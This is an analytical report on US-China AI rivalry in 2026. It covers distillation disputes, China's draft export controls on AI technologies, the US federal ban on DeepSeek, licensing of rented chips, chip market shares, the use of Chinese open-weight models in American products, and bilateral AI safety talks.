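Distillation, training one model on another's answers, was a dispute between companies until the American government took it up. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Washington could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of it, according to a Reuters report carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

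MOFCOM had replied to Bessent on 27 July. Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) gives the ministry's two main arguments. One is that leading Chinese and American models have come out at about the same time, so the Chinese ones cannot be copies. This argument is weak because distillation is quick and can improve a model that is already well advanced. Anthropic, for example, accused Alibaba of a six-week campaign.

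The ministry's other argument was that many American companies distil Chinese models too. Whether the practices are comparable depends on the terms each company sets for its model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot publishes Kimi's trained parameters for others to adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Breaking those terms is not necessarily a crime, and distillation is a standard technique.

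Nobody outside the companies can say how much of China's progress comes from using US models to train its own. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who said Washington saw the practice as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Punishing a developer and keeping its models out of the country are separate problems. Sanctions on Moonshot would leave American companies with the copies of Kimi they have already downloaded, and a ban on using Kimi would not undo any distillation. Supporters of a ban mostly fear that China is using cheap, capable models to make American companies dependent on them. Howard Lutnick had said he wanted to make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's chips in the same way.

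Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, arguing that it would make them less competitive. In October the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese. By mid-November the administration had repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies and threatened them with sanctions, but American businesses were still free to use their models.

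### The October export catalogue

On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts, the same list that gave it a veto over the sale of TikTok's algorithm. Twenty-three of them concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Their Announcement No. 48 (2026) invited comments until 15 November and introduced a temporary rule that took effect at once and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

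Under the temporary rule, a company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. The company must report the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. The rule also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

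The detailed limits are in an annex. Rong (2026) sets out most of them in the *Southern Window* magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), and the ministry named the two limits on hacking.

| Technology | Export banned | Export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on "important data", or at least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable |
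| AI agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set limits, such as reliably planning a task of 20 or more steps or coordinating at least 60 agents |
| Chips | None | Designs for advanced processors and memory, including those made at 14 nanometres or finer |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |
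| Hacking tools | AI that writes and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |

Chinese data law defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and important data as a wider class whose leak could do serious harm. The data tests apply to models of any size, so a small medical or mapping model could fall under them. A model needs to meet only one of the three tests of scale, the last of which is the vaguest. The draft does not specify which rankings decide the top ten, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

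The figure of 10²⁶ total training calculations also appeared in the abandoned American rule of January 2025. That rule exempted models whose parameters were already public, as does the Chinese draft. Rong notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the draft exempts the published versions of the first two and covers ERNIE, which Baidu keeps private. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is too small to meet the size test. It would meet the top-ten test, but it is exempt because DeepSeek has already published it.

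### Why online access is exempt

Foreign customers can still use a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or an API. In answers published with the announcement, MOFCOM's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer in Brazil who sends a question to Alibaba's servers receives only an answer. Alibaba would need a licence to install the model on the customer's own machines, because the model itself would leave China. Installing it on Alibaba's own cloud abroad carries less risk, and the company could get a licence automatically.

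China thus took the opposite position from the US order on Claude models in June, which treated an answer to a foreigner as an export. The Chinese position is closer to the American government's earlier opinions on remote software. It also suits Chinese companies, which earn money abroad by selling access. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while selling access and operations abroad, as EconoTimes reported. The exemption leaves Chinese models open to distillation by foreign rivals, a practice Washington accuses China of, and Chinese officials evidently accept that.

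They also allowed for future open-weight releases. A company that wants to publish a new restricted model can get an automatic licence, which the ministry says will only require the company to report the export. This still gives officials advance notice of a release and a procedure they could use to stop it.

DeepSeek and MiniMax used the registration system within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said that both had completed registration and gone on to open-source release and overseas licensing. Headlines called this approval, but under the temporary rule companies are only asked for information, and the rule mentions no permit. The post was surely meant to reassure foreign users, who had read that week that China was closing its AI industry. It did not settle what happens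 when a Chinese laboratory trains or runs a model on foreign-owned servers. Reuters quoted a person briefed on the matter as saying that researchers at several laboratories were asking for guidance on this.

### Whether the catalogue was a reply

MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it targeted no country, as it had said of the 2020 revision that affected TikTok. The claim has better support this time. Yuyuan Tantian says officials began drafting in the first half of 2026, and two lawyers who took part in the consultations described a version several months older. In July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) was already summarising the ministry's talks with companies. The revision also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which would have no place in a reply to an American AI measure.

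Rong traces the catalogue to Manus, the start-up that China blocked Meta from buying in April 2026. Manus had moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore before agreeing to the sale, and in August it announced that it was independent again. Officials had to use an investment review to stop a deal already under way. Under the new catalogue, they could have required permission when the technology first passed to a foreign owner.

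Rong also calls such lists a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance. The timing is consistent with that, because the comment period closed days before Xi and Trump were due to meet, so Beijing could soften or harden the final text afterwards. But if bargaining had been the main purpose, the ministry probably would not have exempted the apps and downloads that Americans use.

### The federal ban on DeepSeek

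On 19 October, three days after China published its draft, the Department of Homeland Security released an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The department had issued the order in late July, so it cannot have been a response to the Chinese draft, despite the timing. The ministry had also begun drafting before the department issued the order.

ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that the order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, those of its affiliates, and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek, and bars them from buying any of these. The notice said that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. The clause on other companies' products is the broadest, because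 a contractor that builds a search tool on a downloaded copy of DeepSeek has to replace it even if no data ever leaves the United States.

The order does not cover private companies, the public or the armed forces, and it names no other Chinese developer. It does not restrict Alibaba, although Reuters had found in September that a US government website for searching proposed regulations ran on an Alibaba model. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), MOFCOM protested on 20 October as if Washington had told civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies in general. That overstates the order, though Chinese companies could reasonably wonder whether they would be restricted next.

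### Why China only protested

The ministry called the ban "discriminatory", the condition for retaliation under both the Data Security Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. It said it would take all necessary measures but announced none. In August it had threatened further sanctions if Washington adopted new restrictions. The ban was an early test of that threat, although the department had issued the order a few days before the threat and published it afterwards.

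China could not retaliate in kind, just as it could not when other governments banned DeepSeek in 2025, because it had no American chatbots to ban. It could retaliate in another sector, as the August package had just shown, but the loss to DeepSeek was small because it gives its models away and federal agencies were never important customers. The FCC's bans, by contrast, stopped Chinese manufacturers from selling physical goods in a large market.

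Beijing also benefits from American demand for Chinese models, which a harsher response might have damaged. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investment and talent to start-ups, and undercut the expensive services of American companies. They also suit developers that lack the chips to serve many users, because users supply their own. If Beijing wants American start-ups to keep lobbying against a ban on Kimi, it has good reason to avoid a dispute over DeepSeek on civil servants' computers.

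Beijing also had a diplomatic reason for restraint. Xi was about to host Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI only a month earlier, which the ministry's statement urged Washington to use. The evidence does not show whether the small losses or the approaching summit mattered more.

### Making companies disclose Chinese models

After banning one Chinese developer from civilian agencies, American officials looked for a way to discourage private use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters did not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

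The proposal would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it mostly uses American models, and that its few Chinese ones are open-source and run through approved providers in the United States. Two Republican House committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash to ask about their use of Chinese AI. One of them, John Moolenaar, welcomed the proposal and argued that risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

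He has a point, since a model can have hidden flaws wherever it runs. But a notice on a website would not tell a customer whether the model had such flaws, or whether the company sent data to China. It would work mostly through embarrassment. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising technology, in words much like those the foreign ministry had used over DeepSeek. The proposal makes more sense as a response to the success of China's open models than to any Chinese restriction.

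### Licences for rented chips

On 16 November the United States extended its licensing to remote access, the renting of computing power from chips in other countries. Until then, a Shanghai company could rent Nvidia's best processors over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, even though Nvidia could not ship them to Shanghai.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had concluded earlier in 2026 that China was using the cloud to get around the chip controls. It linked China's dependence on foreign computing to the weakness of its own chips and complained that Washington had not fully exploited this dependence.

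The new rule requires licences for remote access above a set volume of computing. It names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, most likely because Chinese companies rent or build data centres there. ByteDance has expanded in Malaysia, and TikTok has committed to a large site in north-eastern Brazil. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia through a local telecom company. A volume threshold makes sense because answering a few customers' questions takes little computing power, while training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

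Of the American measures since August, the one on rented chips could hurt Chinese AI developers the most. DeepSeek had few government users to lose, but the large Chinese laboratories rely on foreign data centres for chips they cannot buy at home. China's draft catalogue could also apply to this practice, if officials decide that training a model on a foreign company's servers counts as exporting the technology. A Chinese laboratory could then need Beijing's permission to send its model to a data centre in Malaysia and Washington's permission to use the chips there.

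No Chinese action that year plausibly triggered the rule. It closes a gap that American legislators had complained about for years, much as the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 closed the gap for subsidiaries. MOFCOM issued its rare-earth rules within ten days of the Affiliates Rule. This time China threatened countermeasures the day after the new rule, on 17 November, just before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

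### The truce in November

The threat came as the 2025 trade truce was about to expire. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November, that of China's October 2025 controls on 10 November, and that of China's ban on mineral sales to the United States on 27 November. Beijing could therefore retaliate without any new measures by letting its mineral controls return, which would hurt American industry far more than anything in the August package.

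Until then, both governments had kept their disputes separate from the truce. None of China's five measures in August affected the minerals covered by the suspensions, even though MOFCOM accused Washington of violating the two presidents' agreement. China's response to the DeepSeek ban did not mention rare earths either.

Whether the suspensions continue past those dates is better evidence of China's intentions than the wording of its threat. If China extends them while the remote access rule stays in force, it values American restraint on tariffs and subsidiaries more than access to rented chips, and the threat was mostly for show. If it lets the mineral controls return and cites the rule as the reason, that is cross-sector retaliation of the kind that made Washington suspend the Affiliates Rule in 2025. If both sides let their suspensions lapse, the returning controls would be weak evidence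 of a response to the remote access rule, because each government would only be resuming measures it adopted a year earlier.

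## How far AI has split along national lines

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese AI industries had separated much further in chips than in models. Chinese data centres got most of their new AI processors from Chinese makers, while a growing number of American companies built products on models published by Chinese laboratories. The leading American chatbots were still not offered in China. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore needed US government permission to import Nvidia's best chips, although neither country had restricted any country's AI.

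### Chips

The market research firm IDC counts shipments to China of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* covers 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. The 2025 shares given below for Chinese makers are calculated from IDC's shipment figures.

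| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | about 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 3% | 4% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. If that was 34 per cent of the market, the market totalled about 2 million, roughly half the 4 million shipped in all of 2025. This suggests that, by number of chips, Chinese makers were replacing Nvidia in a market that had hardly grown. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

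Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company held about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market before the export controls, in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Some accounts put its share at zero by late 2025, but IDC's figures contradict them. If IDC's two reports count chips in the same way, Nvidia still shipped about a million accelerators to China in the second half of 2025. Smuggling may partly explain this. According to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%"), IDC did not specify which products made up the 34 per cent, or whether they included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China.

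Counting chips also overstates the Chinese makers' position, because a Huawei processor does less computing than Nvidia's best. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the domestic share above half by July but found Nvidia still ahead in training the most advanced models. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. They named Cambricon, which had a 5 per cent share, as one of the likely winners.

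IDC's figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the American rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese customers above 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H200 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Small Chinese developers and video apps running recommendation systems can therefore keep renting chips, but a laboratory training a leading model probably needs a licence to do so.

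### Chinese models in American products

By mid-2026 Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up whose AI assistants manage e-mail and meetings, was paying Anthropic more than it paid its two dozen or so employees. It moved its work to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its models to a tenth, according to Li Wenhan's *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026). The article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in the story, but Flo Crivello, who runs Lindy.ai, had given the same account to the American broadcaster NPR.

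DeepSeek's share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose from about 9 per cent in January to 18 per cent in June. Ramp, which manages spending for more than 50,000 businesses, listed DeepSeek among its fastest-growing software vendors that month. Neither figure measures the whole American market. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and can switch models easily, while large companies tend to buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Chinese models are also cheap, so their share of spending would be much smaller than their share of text.

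Airbnb's statements show how hard it is to tell which models a large company uses. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. By November 2026, after questions from Congress, the company was stressing that it mostly used American models. It may have changed its mix of models, but it also had good reason to play down Qwen, as did any other company that feared similar questions.

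American companies would not use Chinese models if they were much worse than American ones. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking of models for writing web pages, within hours of the model's release in July. It scored 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. On the scale such rankings normally use, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer Kimi's page about 57 per cent of the time, which is a narrow lead in one kind of task.

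Broader tests still favour the closed American models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that in early December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in October. A three-month lag matters little for an e-mail assistant, but an American company that wants to run a model on its own computers falls about three months further behind if it refuses to use a Chinese one.

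### Why a published model is hard to ban

A government can block a chatbot's website and have its app removed from stores. But once a company has downloaded a published model's files, it can run the model without contacting the developer, so there is no connection for a government to block. The company can also retrain the model, rename it and build it into a product, where a customer or an inspector may have no easy way to recognise it. Chinese experts quoted by Zhang concluded that an American ban would be unenforceable.

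A ban on Chinese models could still have some effect, because the largest ones need a great deal of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about twenty H200 chips, which would cost more than half a million dollars at the price in China's orders. Few start-ups own such machines, so most would use Kimi through a cloud company, which the government can regulate. A ban could also keep big firms and government contractors away from Chinese models, since they have lawyers and auditors. Existing copies would keep working, but new versions would be harder to get, so the copies would fall further behind every few months.

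American officials have considered several restrictions on Chinese AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, one proposal would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for later failures. It would have applied to cloud companies, where a ban could work. Another proposal would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. A listing restricts what Americans send to a company, so it wouldn't by itself make downloading Kimi illegal, though many firms would probably stop to be safe. Officials worried about innovation blocked draft rules in 2025, but several of those officials had left by July 2026. Those who remained preferred procurement rules and public warnings, which one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

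### Users and rules

China blocks American chatbots, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve China, but most people elsewhere can use DeepSeek. DeepSeek has a large share of the market in Russia, which OpenAI also does not support. American companies' exclusions have therefore helped create something like a Chinese sphere among users, even though no government has banned ChatGPT in response to a ban on DeepSeek.

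The split in rules is harder to measure. On paper, the rules have become more alike, since China has written several American thresholds into its own export rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese or American company can comply by changing its conduct. But American and Chinese security rules depend on nationality or ownership, which a company cannot easily change. Different countries' rules can also conflict. A company can meet both Italian and Korean privacy law, but it cannot both give documents to European investigators and obey an order from China's Ministry of Justice not to assist them.

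### What restrictions cost the countries that impose them

The best-known measurement of the cost to American suppliers is an earlier Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024). It identified Chinese companies under US export controls, traced their American suppliers through supply-chain data, and compared those suppliers with unaffected firms. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than the market would predict, a combined loss of some $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones not under the controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

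The study measured suppliers' losses from the controls but not any gain in security. Its findings also fit ordinary suppliers better than Nvidia in 2026. A company with more orders than it can fill loses less when one country stops buying, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Washington evidently thought chips were scarce, since its H200 rule barred sales to China that would reduce supplies for American buyers. Huang nevertheless complained repeatedly that the controls had forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. That figure is the size of the market, which is more than Nvidia would have earned from it, and he had a strong incentive to choose a large number.

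*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Cerdeiro, Eugster, Mano and colleagues (2021), models a world in which the main technology powers stop trading high-tech goods with one another. It combines the losses from reduced trade, from labour and capital moving to less productive uses, and from slower spread of foreign knowledge, and estimates that many economies would lose around 5 per cent of their output. A later IMF paper, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), estimates losses of 8 to 12 per cent in some countries if technological decoupling is combined with a severe break in trade.

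Both IMF papers describe a break that has not happened, and they predate the spread of Chinese open-weight models. These models weaken the link between trade and knowledge, because an engineer in São Paulo can study and adapt Qwen without importing anything from China. The 5 per cent figure depends partly on that link. The IMF's figures are therefore more useful as a warning about a complete split than as an estimate of the damage so far.

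The cost of restricting models would fall mainly on the start-ups that had lobbied against a ban. Lindy.ai would pay about ten times as much to run its assistants if it returned to its old supplier at the old prices. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

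Chip restrictions imposed by Washington and Beijing have both hurt China. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the model's parameters let foreign companies with better chips run it instead, but those companies then collected much of the revenue.

### Third countries after the June shutdown

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, customers in Europe, Canada and Asia lost access because of an American order that their governments had no say in. They could still use models from OpenAI and Google and Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Anyone with enough hardware could also download a model from a Chinese developer or from Mistral, the best-known French developer.

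The shutdown still gave foreign companies a reason to prefer a downloaded model, since neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy on a company's own computers. Its effect on their choices is hard to separate from the effects of price and quality, because Kimi K3 came out only sixteen days after Fable 5 returned. The eighteen-day shutdown was also too short for most companies to rebuild their software around another supplier. European governments do not seem to have restricted American AI in return, and the end of the shutdown soon removed the reason to do so.

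Singapore moved closer to the American companies. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened an office there and signed an agreement with the government in October, less than four months after cutting Singaporeans off. OpenAI had started a laboratory there in May. Singapore is a small state that already uses Claude and ChatGPT heavily, and it had more to gain from a close relationship with their makers than from protesting.

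### Five countries under the November chip rule

The November rule put lasting pressure on third countries. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Stan notes that the Commerce Department also threatened to respond with import restrictions, further licence rules and Entity List designations if governments tolerate evasion.

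Malaysia, where data centres had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, had the most to lose, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially sent its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

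On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not easily enforce the rule because it had no proper records of who was buying the chips. It had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced processors, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The US and Singapore are both investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own inquiries despite repeated requests. Malaysia and Singapore were willing to police American rules but wanted information in return, which is a modest form of specific reciprocity.

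The same day, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar seems to have been describing a wider trade negotiation, because the November rule mainly concerns chips going into Malaysia.

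By 6 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had raised the US chip restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to discuss them with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto. He wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). He also mentioned exports to the United States worth 100 billion ringgit. Malaysia relies on American chips and customers and has little to retaliate with alone, which helps to explain why he was negotiating rather than threatening.

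Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and stressed its good relations with Washington. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws.

Brazil's government was assessing the effect of the US restriction on chip sales to the country, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The rule could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that it has encouraged through its Redata programme. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, stressed that the rule is a licensing system and not an embargo, so its effect depends largely on how many licences Washington grants.

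### Blocs or a connected system

Chip shipments are the best evidence that AI is splitting into national blocs. China has gone from buying nearly all its AI processors from one American company to buying most of them at home, and the new demand pays for Chinese factories that will still need customers if the controls end. The November rule could extend the division to third countries. An American cloud company can open a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one. If Washington is slow to approve licences, American companies will run more of the world's advanced computing, even in countries whose governments refuse to take sides.

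Some American products use Chinese models, which is evidence against a split along national lines. Malaysia is another example. Its government wants Nvidia and Google to invest but insists on staying open to Chinese companies. Countries in this position can run Chinese models on American chips. Neither the United States nor China has made this generally illegal, and it is often the cheapest choice.

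Retaliation explains less of the division than talk of tit-for-tat blocs suggests. China turned down Nvidia's chips after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, and it blocked American platforms long before anyone restricted Chinese AI. The chip split looks more like a deadlock in which the United States wants to keep its lead and China wants its own supply. Retaliation would matter more if Beijing answered the November rule by cutting off minerals or by stopping its laboratories from publishing their models, which would damage the strongest remaining connection.

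That connection also depends on chips. American start-ups use Kimi and DeepSeek because they are nearly as good as the closed models and much cheaper, and Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by renting processors abroad. If the November rule ends those rentals, the three-month gap should widen, and American companies may drop Chinese models even without a ban. If the gap stays the same, Chinese laboratories will have either found enough computing power at home or learned to keep up with less.

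## Government talks on AI safety, 2024 to December 2026

While restricting each other's chips and models, the United States and China also held talks about the dangers AI poses to both. By early December 2026 they had made a joint commitment on nuclear weapons, begun a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Nothing they have published obliges either side to report an incident or hold back a model.

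### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks at a summit in California. Diplomats and White House staff attended, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The American side said afterwards it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a doubling of the rate on semiconductors to 50 per cent.

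Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the only specific limit on the use of AI that the two countries have agreed on. It was easy to accept, since neither government is known to have wanted software to make that decision. It is also vague, because a human would still formally be in control if an officer had only two minutes to approve a launch recommended by a computer.

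The following month, the two governments imposed chip and mineral restrictions on each other. Neither withdrew the nuclear statement, but they held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, agreeing to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Specialists discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

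Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former American officials' view that the talks could help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could read the same argument as a reason to disclose as little as possible. American complaints about Chinese companies were also on the agenda. Asia Times expected the leaders to discuss intellectual property protection and the risks of the most advanced models when they met in September.

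On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for the Trump-Xi talks. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the subject and does not mention the American proposal.

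China's Ministry of Commerce later called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV said Bessent and He had led it. The Geneva participants had been mostly diplomats and security officials. Bessent and He, who now lead the AI talks, also negotiate tariffs and mineral controls, so either can easily link AI safety to trade.

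### The September texts

Trump lowered expectations on 24 September, the day of his White House talks with Xi, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him more fully, including his claim that China took the same position.

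According to Xinhua's account of the talks, Xi said that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed that they continue the dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI together and keep the technology under human control. Trump agreed, according to the same account, that the two sides should keep talking and cooperate more.

Each government published its own version of the result on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both English texts.

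| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names is less important than it looks, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. Researchers use "super intelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to adopt Trump's term. But Beijing kept "AI" throughout its English text, and Xinhua's Chinese version uses the ordinary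 Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

The difference in dates matters more. The Chinese text commits both sides to a session in November, while the American text allows any exchange up to then.

The White House also put limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post that Stan quoted that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing wants a wider dialogue. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, proposed giving more countries a say in its post *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?").

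### What the channel requires

Neither government has published a requirement to report anything through the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two texts set no deadline for a warning and no penalty for failing to give one.

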